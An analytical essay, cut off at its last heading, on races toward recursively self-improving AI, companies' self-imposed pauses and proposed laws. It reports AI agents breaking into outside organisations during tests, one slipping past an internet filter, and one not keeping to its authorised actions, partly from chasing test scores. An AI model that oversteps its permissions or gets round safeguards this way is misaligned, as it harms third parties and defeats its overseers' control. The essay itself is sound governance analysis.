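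The other game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. If A crosses, it gets −0.5 whatever B does. If A holds back, it gets −1.5 if B crosses and 0 if B also holds back. So A still does better to cross if B crosses, but it does better to hold back if B holds back. Once each company is confident that the other will hold back, neither has a reason to cross, and they need no penalties. A doesn't have to be certain, because holding back is the better choice if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will do the same.

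In the prisoner's dilemma, *r* is 0.75 and the damage from two runs adds up. In the stag hunt, *r* is 1.5 and two runs do no more damage than one. If a second run never adds damage, a prisoner's dilemma cannot arise, because both companies gain when both cross if *r* is below 1, and they are in a stag hunt if *r* is above 1.

Conitzer's game is easy to extend to a case halfway between these extremes, where a second run adds half as much damage as the first:

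| Expected damage *r* from one run | What the companies face | What would stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | Both gain if both cross | Nothing in their own interest |
| 0.67 to 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | Penalties or payments |
| 1 to 2 | Stag hunt | Trust in each other |
| Above 2 | Each does best to hold back alone | Understanding the danger |

Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up in the bad outcome of a stag hunt, since not starting RSI is the natural default. He blames habit, as in his story of the candles, and believes companies should be able to agree on the safer course. But he assumes in his game that both companies suffer equally and agree on the size of *r*. If one believes *r* is 0.5 and the other believes it is 3, the more optimistic company will break the limit whatever its rival promises. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse. Conitzer himself thinks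 nobody understands the risks of RSI well enough to call it safe.

### How large the danger has to be

Other work on AI races reaches different conclusions largely because it assumes different sizes of risk and reward. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by someone who teaches philosophy, argues that what matters is whether one side would still build superintelligence after the other had stopped. If winning has value *W* and disaster does harm *D*, going ahead alone makes sense only if the chance of disaster is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect the threshold, because a rival that has stopped cannot win, but it does affect how much each side needs to trust the other before stopping.

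A reader replied that someone who hopes AI will save them from dying of old age might value winning very highly. If they valued winning as much as they feared disaster, the threshold would be 50%. A company's choice may therefore depend on what its chief executive personally hopes to gain.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also describe the race between states as a problem of trust. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race towards it could lead to war between great powers, a loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. States that put survival first should therefore prefer to cooperate. In a RAND report, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that two countries will tend to accelerate if the advantage of being first exceeds the risks they perceive.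 If the perceived risks are larger, cooperation becomes more stable, though the countries may still race. These models share most of their logic, so the dispute is mainly about how dangerous the technology is and how much the winner would gain.

Most of them also treat the choice as a single decision, whereas real companies can watch each other and change speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that can race, pause or go at any speed in between. In their model, safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

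Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 20% a year, its rival's progress at full speed lowers them by 10%, and safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety knowledge, each firm's profits grow 5 percentage points faster a year, while a firm that races alone gains 10 points. If the yearly risk from racing is below 5%, the firms will not maintain joint restraint. If it is above 10%, endless racing is not stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between 5% and 10%, racing and restraint are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

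Firms in this middle range can restrain each other with a threat. Each keeps its AI development in step with safety work as long as the other does, and races permanently if it sees the other speed up. Secrecy weakens this threat because a firm that can hide its internal progress for a year can build a lead equal to half a year of full-speed work before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh therefore think that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

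Armstrong and his co-authors found the opposite, that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, so learning that a rival is close only tempts a team to cut back on safety. In the later model, a firm that learns of a breach can respond. Openness about progress is therefore more likely to help companies that have already agreed on a limit than companies that are still racing.

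In the later model, if AI is already far ahead of safety knowledge, the leader does better to keep racing than to pause, because a pause would be long and the risk would continue throughout it. The model assumes that safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate whatever the firms do, so it cannot show how much a firm would gain by assigning more staff to safety.

### Changing the game

A pledge can be written so that, like many treaties, it binds nobody until enough parties have signed. In a stag hunt, signing such a pledge carries little risk, because a company never has to hold back alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that has signed still gains by breaking its word, so the pledge also needs a penalty.

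A pledge's chance of taking effect depends heavily on how many signatures it requires. Suppose that each of ten companies is 95% likely to sign, independently of the others. A pledge that needs all ten has only a 60% chance of taking effect, because any one company can block it. A pledge that needs eight has a 99% chance, but it may leave two companies free to break the limit while the others keep to it.

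Side payments can persuade a company to hold back even when it would otherwise always do better by crossing the limit. In the prisoner's dilemma above, holding back lowers A's payoff by 0.25 and raises B's by 0.75. If B pays A 0.5 to hold back, both are better off by 0.25. When both companies are in the same position, their payments would cancel out, but each could deposit 0.5 with a third party and forfeit it if it crossed the limit. Someone would have to check that they kept the agreement. A market in such payments might also tempt new companies to threaten to pursue RSI so that others would pay them not to.

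Sharing the results of research makes winning less important. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states that either race towards superintelligence, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if they win, or go slower with full safety, which they call a pause. If the states are equally advanced and the winner takes everything, each will match the other's pause only if it considers catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the loser still gets 30% of the benefit, 0.8 times is enough. (Both figures assume that the more capable state usually wins.)

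When companies share new medicines, they reduce the penalty for losing without helping anyone cross the limit. Sharing training methods also reduces the penalty, but it enables more groups to cross. Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing discoveries and merging projects, and merging has the advantage of reducing the number of competitors.

Jeremy Howard's proposal, in the thread that Willison reproduced, would restrict only the leader and give everyone else access to its best model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader may also hold back while its rival catches up, but both firms then slow down to match progress on safety. Howard's rule doesn't include that slowdown. It would bring the companies closer together and let them keep overtaking each other, and in Armstrong's model, teams take the least care when the race is close. A limit on the leader would be safer if everyone also had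 to stop at a set level of capability.

### Whether a worse rival would win

Companies and states often say they cannot stop because a more reckless rival would then win. Roussel and colleagues quote a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a one-sided moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. The institute pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a path to superintelligence and investments of more than $53 billion.

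A rival is a reason not to stop only if it could win, would continue whatever the first group did, and would produce a worse result than a race between the two. In Roussel's model, pausing can be the better choice even when some of these conditions hold. In one example, a leading state has an 88% chance of winning if both sides race and a 62% chance if it alone pauses. If both states consider a catastrophe less than about 1.4 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both race. Between about 1.4 and 3.6 times, the leader pauses and the rival races on. The pause makes the rival more likely to win, but the leader still prefers it because racing adds to the danger. Above 3.6 times, the rival pauses too, so the warning that it would continue is false.

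These figures depend on the assumed 15% risk, which comes from surveys of researchers. The paper had not been peer-reviewed, and Anthony Aguirre, who co-wrote it, campaigns for such a moratorium.

A race can also make both sides more careless. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20% if a careful company wins the race and 30% if a reckless one does. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 25%. If the careful company drops out, the reckless one has nobody close behind and may take more care. If that lowers its risk to 20%, the world is safer even though the worse company wins. But if the reckless company hurries just as much when it is alone, the risk stays at 30%, and the careful company would have been right to stay in the race.

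A company that says it must cross the limit because of its rivals may also be making an excuse. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company would cross even if it knew that its rivals had stopped, so their behaviour is not its real reason. One way to test the claim is to offer the company a pledge that takes effect only when its rivals sign too and outsiders can check that every company complies. A company whose only worry is its rivals has little to lose by signing. A company might still refuse in good faith because it doubts that the checks would work, but it should then be able to say which checks would satisfy it.

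Even a sincere person can be wrong about a rival. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain a chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he came to believe that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues. According to Bostrom and his co-authors, this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

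## Limits that AI companies set for themselves

A frontier developer can limit its own research without waiting for a law or for its rivals to agree. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all set such limits in writing before 2026. In 2026 the limits became harder to maintain, and the companies had to decide whether to keep, rewrite or add to them.

### From a test to a decision

Most company limits are conditional thresholds. Staff test a model for a dangerous ability, and if the model crosses the threshold, the company must add particular safeguards or hold the model back until it can add them. An executive or a board decides whether the model crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

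Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Other leading companies followed with their own versions, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic modelled its safety levels on those of American biology laboratories. As Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) describes them, a level 2 model might give advice on biological weapons, but unreliably or in no more detail than a web search. A level 3 model could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use such a weapon. For a level 3 model, Anthropic had to improve security and block dangerous answers. If it could not do so at once, it had to weaken the model or postpone its release.

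In February 2025, staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were about to release their own models, and he was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He still ordered more tests. They took almost a week and showed that the model was less capable than staff had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. The policy delayed a product when Anthropic had commercial reasons to hurry. But the results suited the company, so nobody learned what it would have done if the safeguards had needed another six months.

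Anthropic had already rewritten a promise in the same policy by the time it would have applied that May, when the company released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. In 2023 the company had promised to define level 4 before it reached level 3, and to work out which warning signs testers should look for. Obsolete found that the policy now contained only broad thresholds for level 4 and no detailed warning signs. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up document on its website, but did not mention it in its main list of revisions.

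### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's central promise in its early policy was to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped this promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

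In its new policy, Anthropic separates the measures it plans to take itself from those it recommends for the whole industry, on the grounds that any single developer can do only so much. This reasoning makes sense for dangers such as biological weapons, because if Anthropic withholds a model that can help make one, an attacker may get the same help from a rival's model. It makes less sense for an accident in Anthropic's own laboratory, because a company that stops running a dangerous self-improvement loop removes its own share of the risk, whatever its rivals do.

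The blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the main change is that Anthropic no longer commits to withholding a potentially unsafe model even if someone else has already released one. Many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its word, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic could answer that it changed the policy openly, and that an honest statement of what it will do is more useful than a promise it expects to break. That is a fair defence of the new policy, but in making it Anthropic would concede that the old promise depended on circumstances outside its control.

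Making a pause depend on a large lead also weakens the limit when it is most needed. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take the least care when they are close together. A company only two weeks ahead has the strongest reason to cut corners because, unlike a company far ahead, it can't stop without risking its lead. By Amodei's own estimate, American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition for a pause may seldom be met.

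### An offer to slow down together

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, co-written by its co-founder Jack Clark. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the company warned that AI might design and train its own successors within two years, and called on the major laboratories to slow or temporarily pause frontier research. Aguirre welcomed this at the time, saying in the Future of Life Institute's *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026) that companies' recognition of the need for a slowdown "should give everyone hope".

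Anthropic offered to slow down only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by a software developer. In June, he had dismissed the offer as a pledge the company would never have to keep, because a rival would always refuse. Anthropic did tell its rivals that it would slow down if they all did, which was more than a refusal, but it committed to nothing in the meantime.

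### Pauses after the break-ins

The first real halts of 2026 followed accidents. After OpenAI found in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. Axios reported on 18 August that the pause had lasted two weeks and covered training meant to prepare the latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

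Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three outside organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic said at the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

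Fortune (2026) reported that the two companies gave similar accounts of the cause. Anthropic described "motivated reasoning" in its Mythos 5 model, which kept treating its surroundings as a simulation after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet. Redwood Research, one of the outside groups OpenAI brought in, attributed the behaviour of OpenAI's agents to the pursuit of high test scores and did not find a longer-term scheme. Both companies said their reinforcement learning tasks were part of the problem.

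In September, OpenAI announced another pause, this time of "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributed the decision to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to incidents that summer in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so the company itself would decide when to resume.

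This pause came closer to limiting self-improvement than its wording suggests. AI agents need tools to write and run experiments, so without them OpenAI's strongest models could do little research on their successors. The company could still have used weaker models for this work.

News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. A company that withholds a model from customers loses revenue but can still use the model in its own research.

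OpenAI and Anthropic stopped because their agents had misbehaved in ways that outsiders could see or might soon discover. None of these decisions was triggered by a threshold for automated research. If a self-improvement loop sped up quietly, without agents breaking into anyone's servers, neither company would have the same reason to stop.

### The threshold and the share sale

Amodei (2026) had a wider slowdown in mind in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He argued that recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results, and that it "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

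He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Studying AI's dangers on the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 were capable enough to deceive and to carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn from them how such behaviour arises. He believed an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

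Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The release was consistent with the essay, in which Amodei defined pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and said it did not mean halting training. But he did not say how many weeks or months that should take, so nobody could tell whether a particular release came too soon.

Anthropic's scaling policy had a threshold for self-improvement. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company wrote in the public version of its share-offering document, filed on 26 October, that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and said the next day that it had met the definition. Its shares began trading on 19 November.

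Anthropic told investors that the threshold had been crossed but announced no halt in response. A threshold that leads only to disclosure can still usefully warn outsiders, but it is not a hard limit. The disclosure was more trustworthy in a share sale than it would have been in a blog post, because, as Tech Trenches points out, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Investors can hold a company to what it tells them about its research, but the people whom that research might harm usually cannot.

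### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed what Anthropic had already done by itself. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model in research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and other safety problems is exempt.

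Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic had also held back full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. The pause was to last until the company was better at detecting misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling such delays "costly".

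He said that no incident had caused the training delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic was using the time to build computing systems that better protect its models from theft. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems, though that count does not show how many were serious. According to Freedom Bunker (2026), a site that reposts news articles, the company had moved dozens of technical staff from making models more capable to alignment and security, and more than 100 others were to follow.

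WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The delay is much less substantial compared with the recent acceleration. If Anthropic improves its models at twice the earlier pace, as METR estimated, but stops completely for six weeks of the year, it still makes about 1.8 times as much progress that year as it would have at the earlier pace (2 × 46/52). The real reduction was probably smaller, because postponing one training run does not stop other research.

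The 14-day wait allows at most 26 self-improvement cycles a year. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei recommended for a law would allow at most four to six.

Well below that ceiling, the wait has little effect because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model lets them work 20% faster, they lose 2.3 days during a 14-day wait, because the new model would have let them do the same work in 11.7 days. With a 90-day wait, they would lose 15 days. If the new model doubled their speed, the losses would be 7 days and 45 days. A waiting period therefore delays a company's research most when a new model is much better than the last, which is also when people have the best reason to examine it first.

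Amodei compares a waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor and says it would give people time to study a new model before it helps build another. Two weeks is long enough for tests like those on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR needed about eleven weeks to assess Anthropic's acceleration, but it was studying a whole company's research rather than a single model.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers the offer almost worthless in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he took Amodei to be proposing to slow to about 50. After the second essay, he revised this to 85. He wants the driver to stop. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might reach dangerous levels of capability once recursive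 self-improvement takes off, and six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days.

Amodei might not dispute the arithmetic. He called the wait an experiment and a first small step, said Anthropic might lengthen it, and argued that even a short wait keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. He adopted 14 days but recommended 60 to 90, which suggests roughly how much more restraint Anthropic would accept if its competitors had to accept it too.

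Outsiders cannot easily check either measure. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the essay does not say who will check the 14 days or record which jobs used the new model. The exemption for safety work is also a difficulty, because Anthropic would decide for itself what qualifies. For example, if a new model finds thousands of faulty exercises in the training data, removing them may make the next model both more honest and more capable.

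Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had delayed pretraining for more than a month to protect a new model from theft, and had warned them that safety measures might slow its gains relative to competitors. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay. Investors evidently did not regard the measures as a disaster, but the rise is poor evidence of what restraint costs, because investors had known about the delay for weeks and index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason.

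### Warning about self-improvement while pursuing it

Twelve days before the second essay, public figures signed a statement calling on people to curb Anthropic's political influence and reject its "reckless bid for technological dominance". The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the historian Rutger Bregman, several Nobel laureates, and co-founders of two other AI companies, Igor Babuschkin of xAI and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accused Anthropic of wearing "two faces". He wrote that its executives warned in public that recursive self-improvement could lead to extinction, while pursuing it at full speed and telling prospective investors that it was a competitive advantage.

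The Future of Life Institute supported the charge by tracing Anthropic's record. In 2023 Anthropic warned that using advanced AI in AI research could make catastrophic risks worse. That year, a leaked investor presentation described a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". By 2026 Anthropic said openly that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and it told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code. The institute also cited Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause.

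Some of this is unfair. The 2023 presentation was private, but Anthropic described its automated research publicly in June 2026, and anyone could read the share-offering document. The charge also treats partial and full RSI as the same. Anthropic practises partial RSI, while Amodei has called full RSI "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". The harder question for him is where partial RSI becomes full RSI, because each task the company gives Claude brings full RSI nearer, and he has not named a point at which Anthropic would stop handing over tasks.

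Amodei takes part in AI development because he thinks the danger is not fixed but depends on how people build AI. In his view, a careful company can develop safety methods that others copy, and its models can help defend against AI that others build carelessly. He calls this a "Race to the Top". For example, when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

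Dario Amodei says that setting an example works better for the leading company, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent from behind. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi responds that a company that can set an example from second place doesn't need to lead the race. He also considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. If he is right, spreading them would not make up for the faster race.

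Amodei cites Anthropic's record of giving up revenue and parts of its lead. In October he wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic had judged the model too good at attacking software to release to the public. The delay had a real commercial cost, but an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

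Amodei also argues that stopping would be neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. thezvi replies that the first reason applies only to a pause that excludes China, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, since a refusal would show that China is not the obstacle.

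On safety, Amodei writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". thezvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out that he was wrong. Amodei also leaves out everything that an ordinary company limit includes: a test, a threshold, a required response and someone other than the company's leaders to decide.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who has analysed technology executives' manifestos for years, objects to leaving such decisions to Amodei at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares on the strength of an estimated $30 trillion market. Even a sincere chief executive has to answer to investors who paid for growth. Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

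### Whether rivals followed

OpenAI responded most warmly. In September it matched Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that on 30 November OpenAI joined the call for guardrails. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to commit to the same. According to Tech Trenches, they named no threshold, date or enforcement body.

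Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker counts four new frontier models in the Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, and quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". According to KTVU, Google had also had an accident in May, when Gemini broke into three companies during a security test. Google disclosed the break-ins only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

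ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. A Muse model had broken into another company's systems in the summer, when a mistake in a test gave it access to the internet. Unlike Amodei, Zuckerberg concluded that laboratories could police themselves without an industry-wide slowdown. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, but xAI is not publicly known to have delayed any training as a result. All these companies signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September on policing themselves. According to Scripps News, Amodei's proposals against recursive self-improvement go further than the accord.

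| Self-imposed limit | How long it lasted | Who could lift it | Did rivals do the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | September 2023 to February 2026 | Anthropic | Several published similar policies |
| OpenAI's August training pause | Two weeks, longer for its largest run | OpenAI | Anthropic paused some training after its own break-ins |
| OpenAI's hold on GPT-6.1 Astra | From late September | OpenAI | Anthropic later paused general releases; Google did not |
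| Anthropic's pretraining delay | November to January at least | Anthropic | None known by early December |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | From 30 November | Anthropic | None known by early December |

Rivals had only a few days to respond to the last measure, so their silence about it means little yet, but they had known about the pretraining delay since October. The practices that spread most easily were written policies and access for evaluators, which cost far less than losing months of training. Companies that stopped work had usually just had an accident of their own, so a rival's example may have had little influence. This pattern would be expected if companies fear falling behind more than they fear the dangers of their own next step.

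The company that set each limit could also lift it. Anthropic's pledge to pause remained in its written policy for more than two years, but the company removed it as competition grew and its models came closer to the dangers the pledge covered. Amodei hopes to formalise the new measures over time. One way would be to add the 14-day wait to the framework that, as thezvi notes, Anthropic wrote for California's SB 53 separately from its scaling policy. Failing to wait would then break the law, although Anthropic could still amend the framework.

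## Laws that would forbid or slow self-improving AI

A law could stop a company from lifting a limit on its AI research. By early December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States had a law against partial or full recursive self-improvement (RSI). American politicians had proposed a ban on superintelligence and another on self-improving AI, and Amodei had asked Congress for a compulsory waiting period. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that lawmakers in Britain also wanted to ban superintelligence.

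### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The fine for failing to do so can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act does not cover research and development before a model reaches the market.

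The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act, requires somewhat more. Signatories must always assess the risk of losing control of a model, including one that creates or improves other AI autonomously, starting while the model is in development. A company that uses a model only in its own laboratory and never offers it in Europe can largely avoid both the act and the code.

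California's SB 53 directly addresses internal deployment. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks from their own use of a model, including the risk that it evades human oversight. They must also regularly send summaries of these assessments to the state's emergency office. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

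Illinois has a similar measure, SB 315. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a plan that a frontier developer published in June, under which Congress would write all three states' rules into federal law and then stop states from making their own. A federal centre would also measure recursive self-improvement under the plan.

California and New York don't limit how much research a company may automate. A company can comply with their laws by publishing a framework, following it and reporting accidents, even if the framework allows AI to do nearly all the research.

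### The bill against superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both went to committee.

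The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the act defines superintelligence as either AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or AI that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The act would ban developing or deploying either kind. The second definition might cover a system that was mediocre at most things but could release an engineered plague.

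The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to deceive people, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions. The last comes closest to a rule against self-improvement, but a model that writes training code for a different model is not modifying itself. The bill's separate restriction on systems that could help create superintelligence might cover that case.

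The act would also pause development of any system trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not yet released. Afterwards, companies would submit plans before development and need approval before public deployment.

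The threshold, 10^25 operations, is the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and a tenth of California's 10^26. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from the previous year in the US Congress, also used 10^26. The lower figure would affect far more than the leading companies. Meta used nearly 4 × 10^25 operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which anyone has been able to download since 2024. On The Standard's account, a university group that fine-tuned it during the pause would be breaking the law, unless the department's secretary, who could adjust the threshold each year, had raised it far enough.

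The pause could also last a long time. Officials took more than fourteen months to write the 2026 policy on dangerous biological research, even though they did not have to set up a department first. A president could shorten the pause by appointing staff quickly and approving weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

A person who recklessly broke some of the bill's rules could be fined and imprisoned for up to 20 years. Others could be barred from the AI industry for ten years. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the sponsors promise penalties for "any person or entity" that attempts to violate or circumvent the act, and compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolution.

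These descriptions don't limit prison to executives. Recklessness in American criminal law generally means knowing about a serious risk and disregarding it. An engineer who started a forbidden training run could therefore be as liable as the chief executive who ordered it, if both knew the risk. It is less clear which breaches would lead to prison and which only to exclusion from the industry.

### The bill against self-improvement

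Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who represents part of Silicon Valley, plans a narrower bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. He gave CNBC a summary of it on 28 September 2026 but had apparently not introduced it by early December. According to *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026), the bill would forbid models that recursively self-improve and models that alter their own central goals, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. Both bans would stay in force until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity.

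In a television interview reported in IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, Khanna defined self-improving AI as "AI that isn't being trained anymore by human beings" and said nobody could build it yet. He must have meant full RSI, since several companies already practised the partial kind. A law that said only "recursively self-improve" could cover both, because companies use the phrase for both.

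The agency would license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report to the agency. Khanna's criminal penalties would apply to employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment, and to anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system. Sanders's bill would require prosecutors to show recklessness, while Khanna's would require them to show, for an unauthorised deployment, that the person knew what they were doing. This would protect an engineer who was careless or misinformed.

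### A compulsory waiting period

Amodei's proposal of 30 November 2026 outlines a law but is not itself a bill. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and a government body could block models that failed independent tests. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and the companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making models more capable. Amodei wants the fourth of his five principles, a "speed limit", to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

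Under one proposal, a company that trained a new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build a more capable one. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a "qualified agency" could extend the wait. That power may matter more than the number of days. Companies could plan around a single extension, but repeated extensions could turn the wait into a moratorium that lasted until officials were satisfied. A law would have to specify how often the agency could extend the wait, what evidence it would need and whether a company could appeal.

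One candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, which already evaluates models. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that a House draft of June 2026 would establish the centre in law and authorise $100 million a year for it. But the centre's standards would be voluntary under that draft, so it would need new powers to make a company wait.

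Press accounts differ on what companies could not do during the wait. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*, which relays Politico, says models could not autonomously improve their own abilities. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* describes a wider ban on using the most advanced models to improve future ones. Amodei more likely intends the wider ban, because Anthropic's own 14-day rule bars a new model from all research aimed at greater capability, even under human supervision.

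### One company under each law

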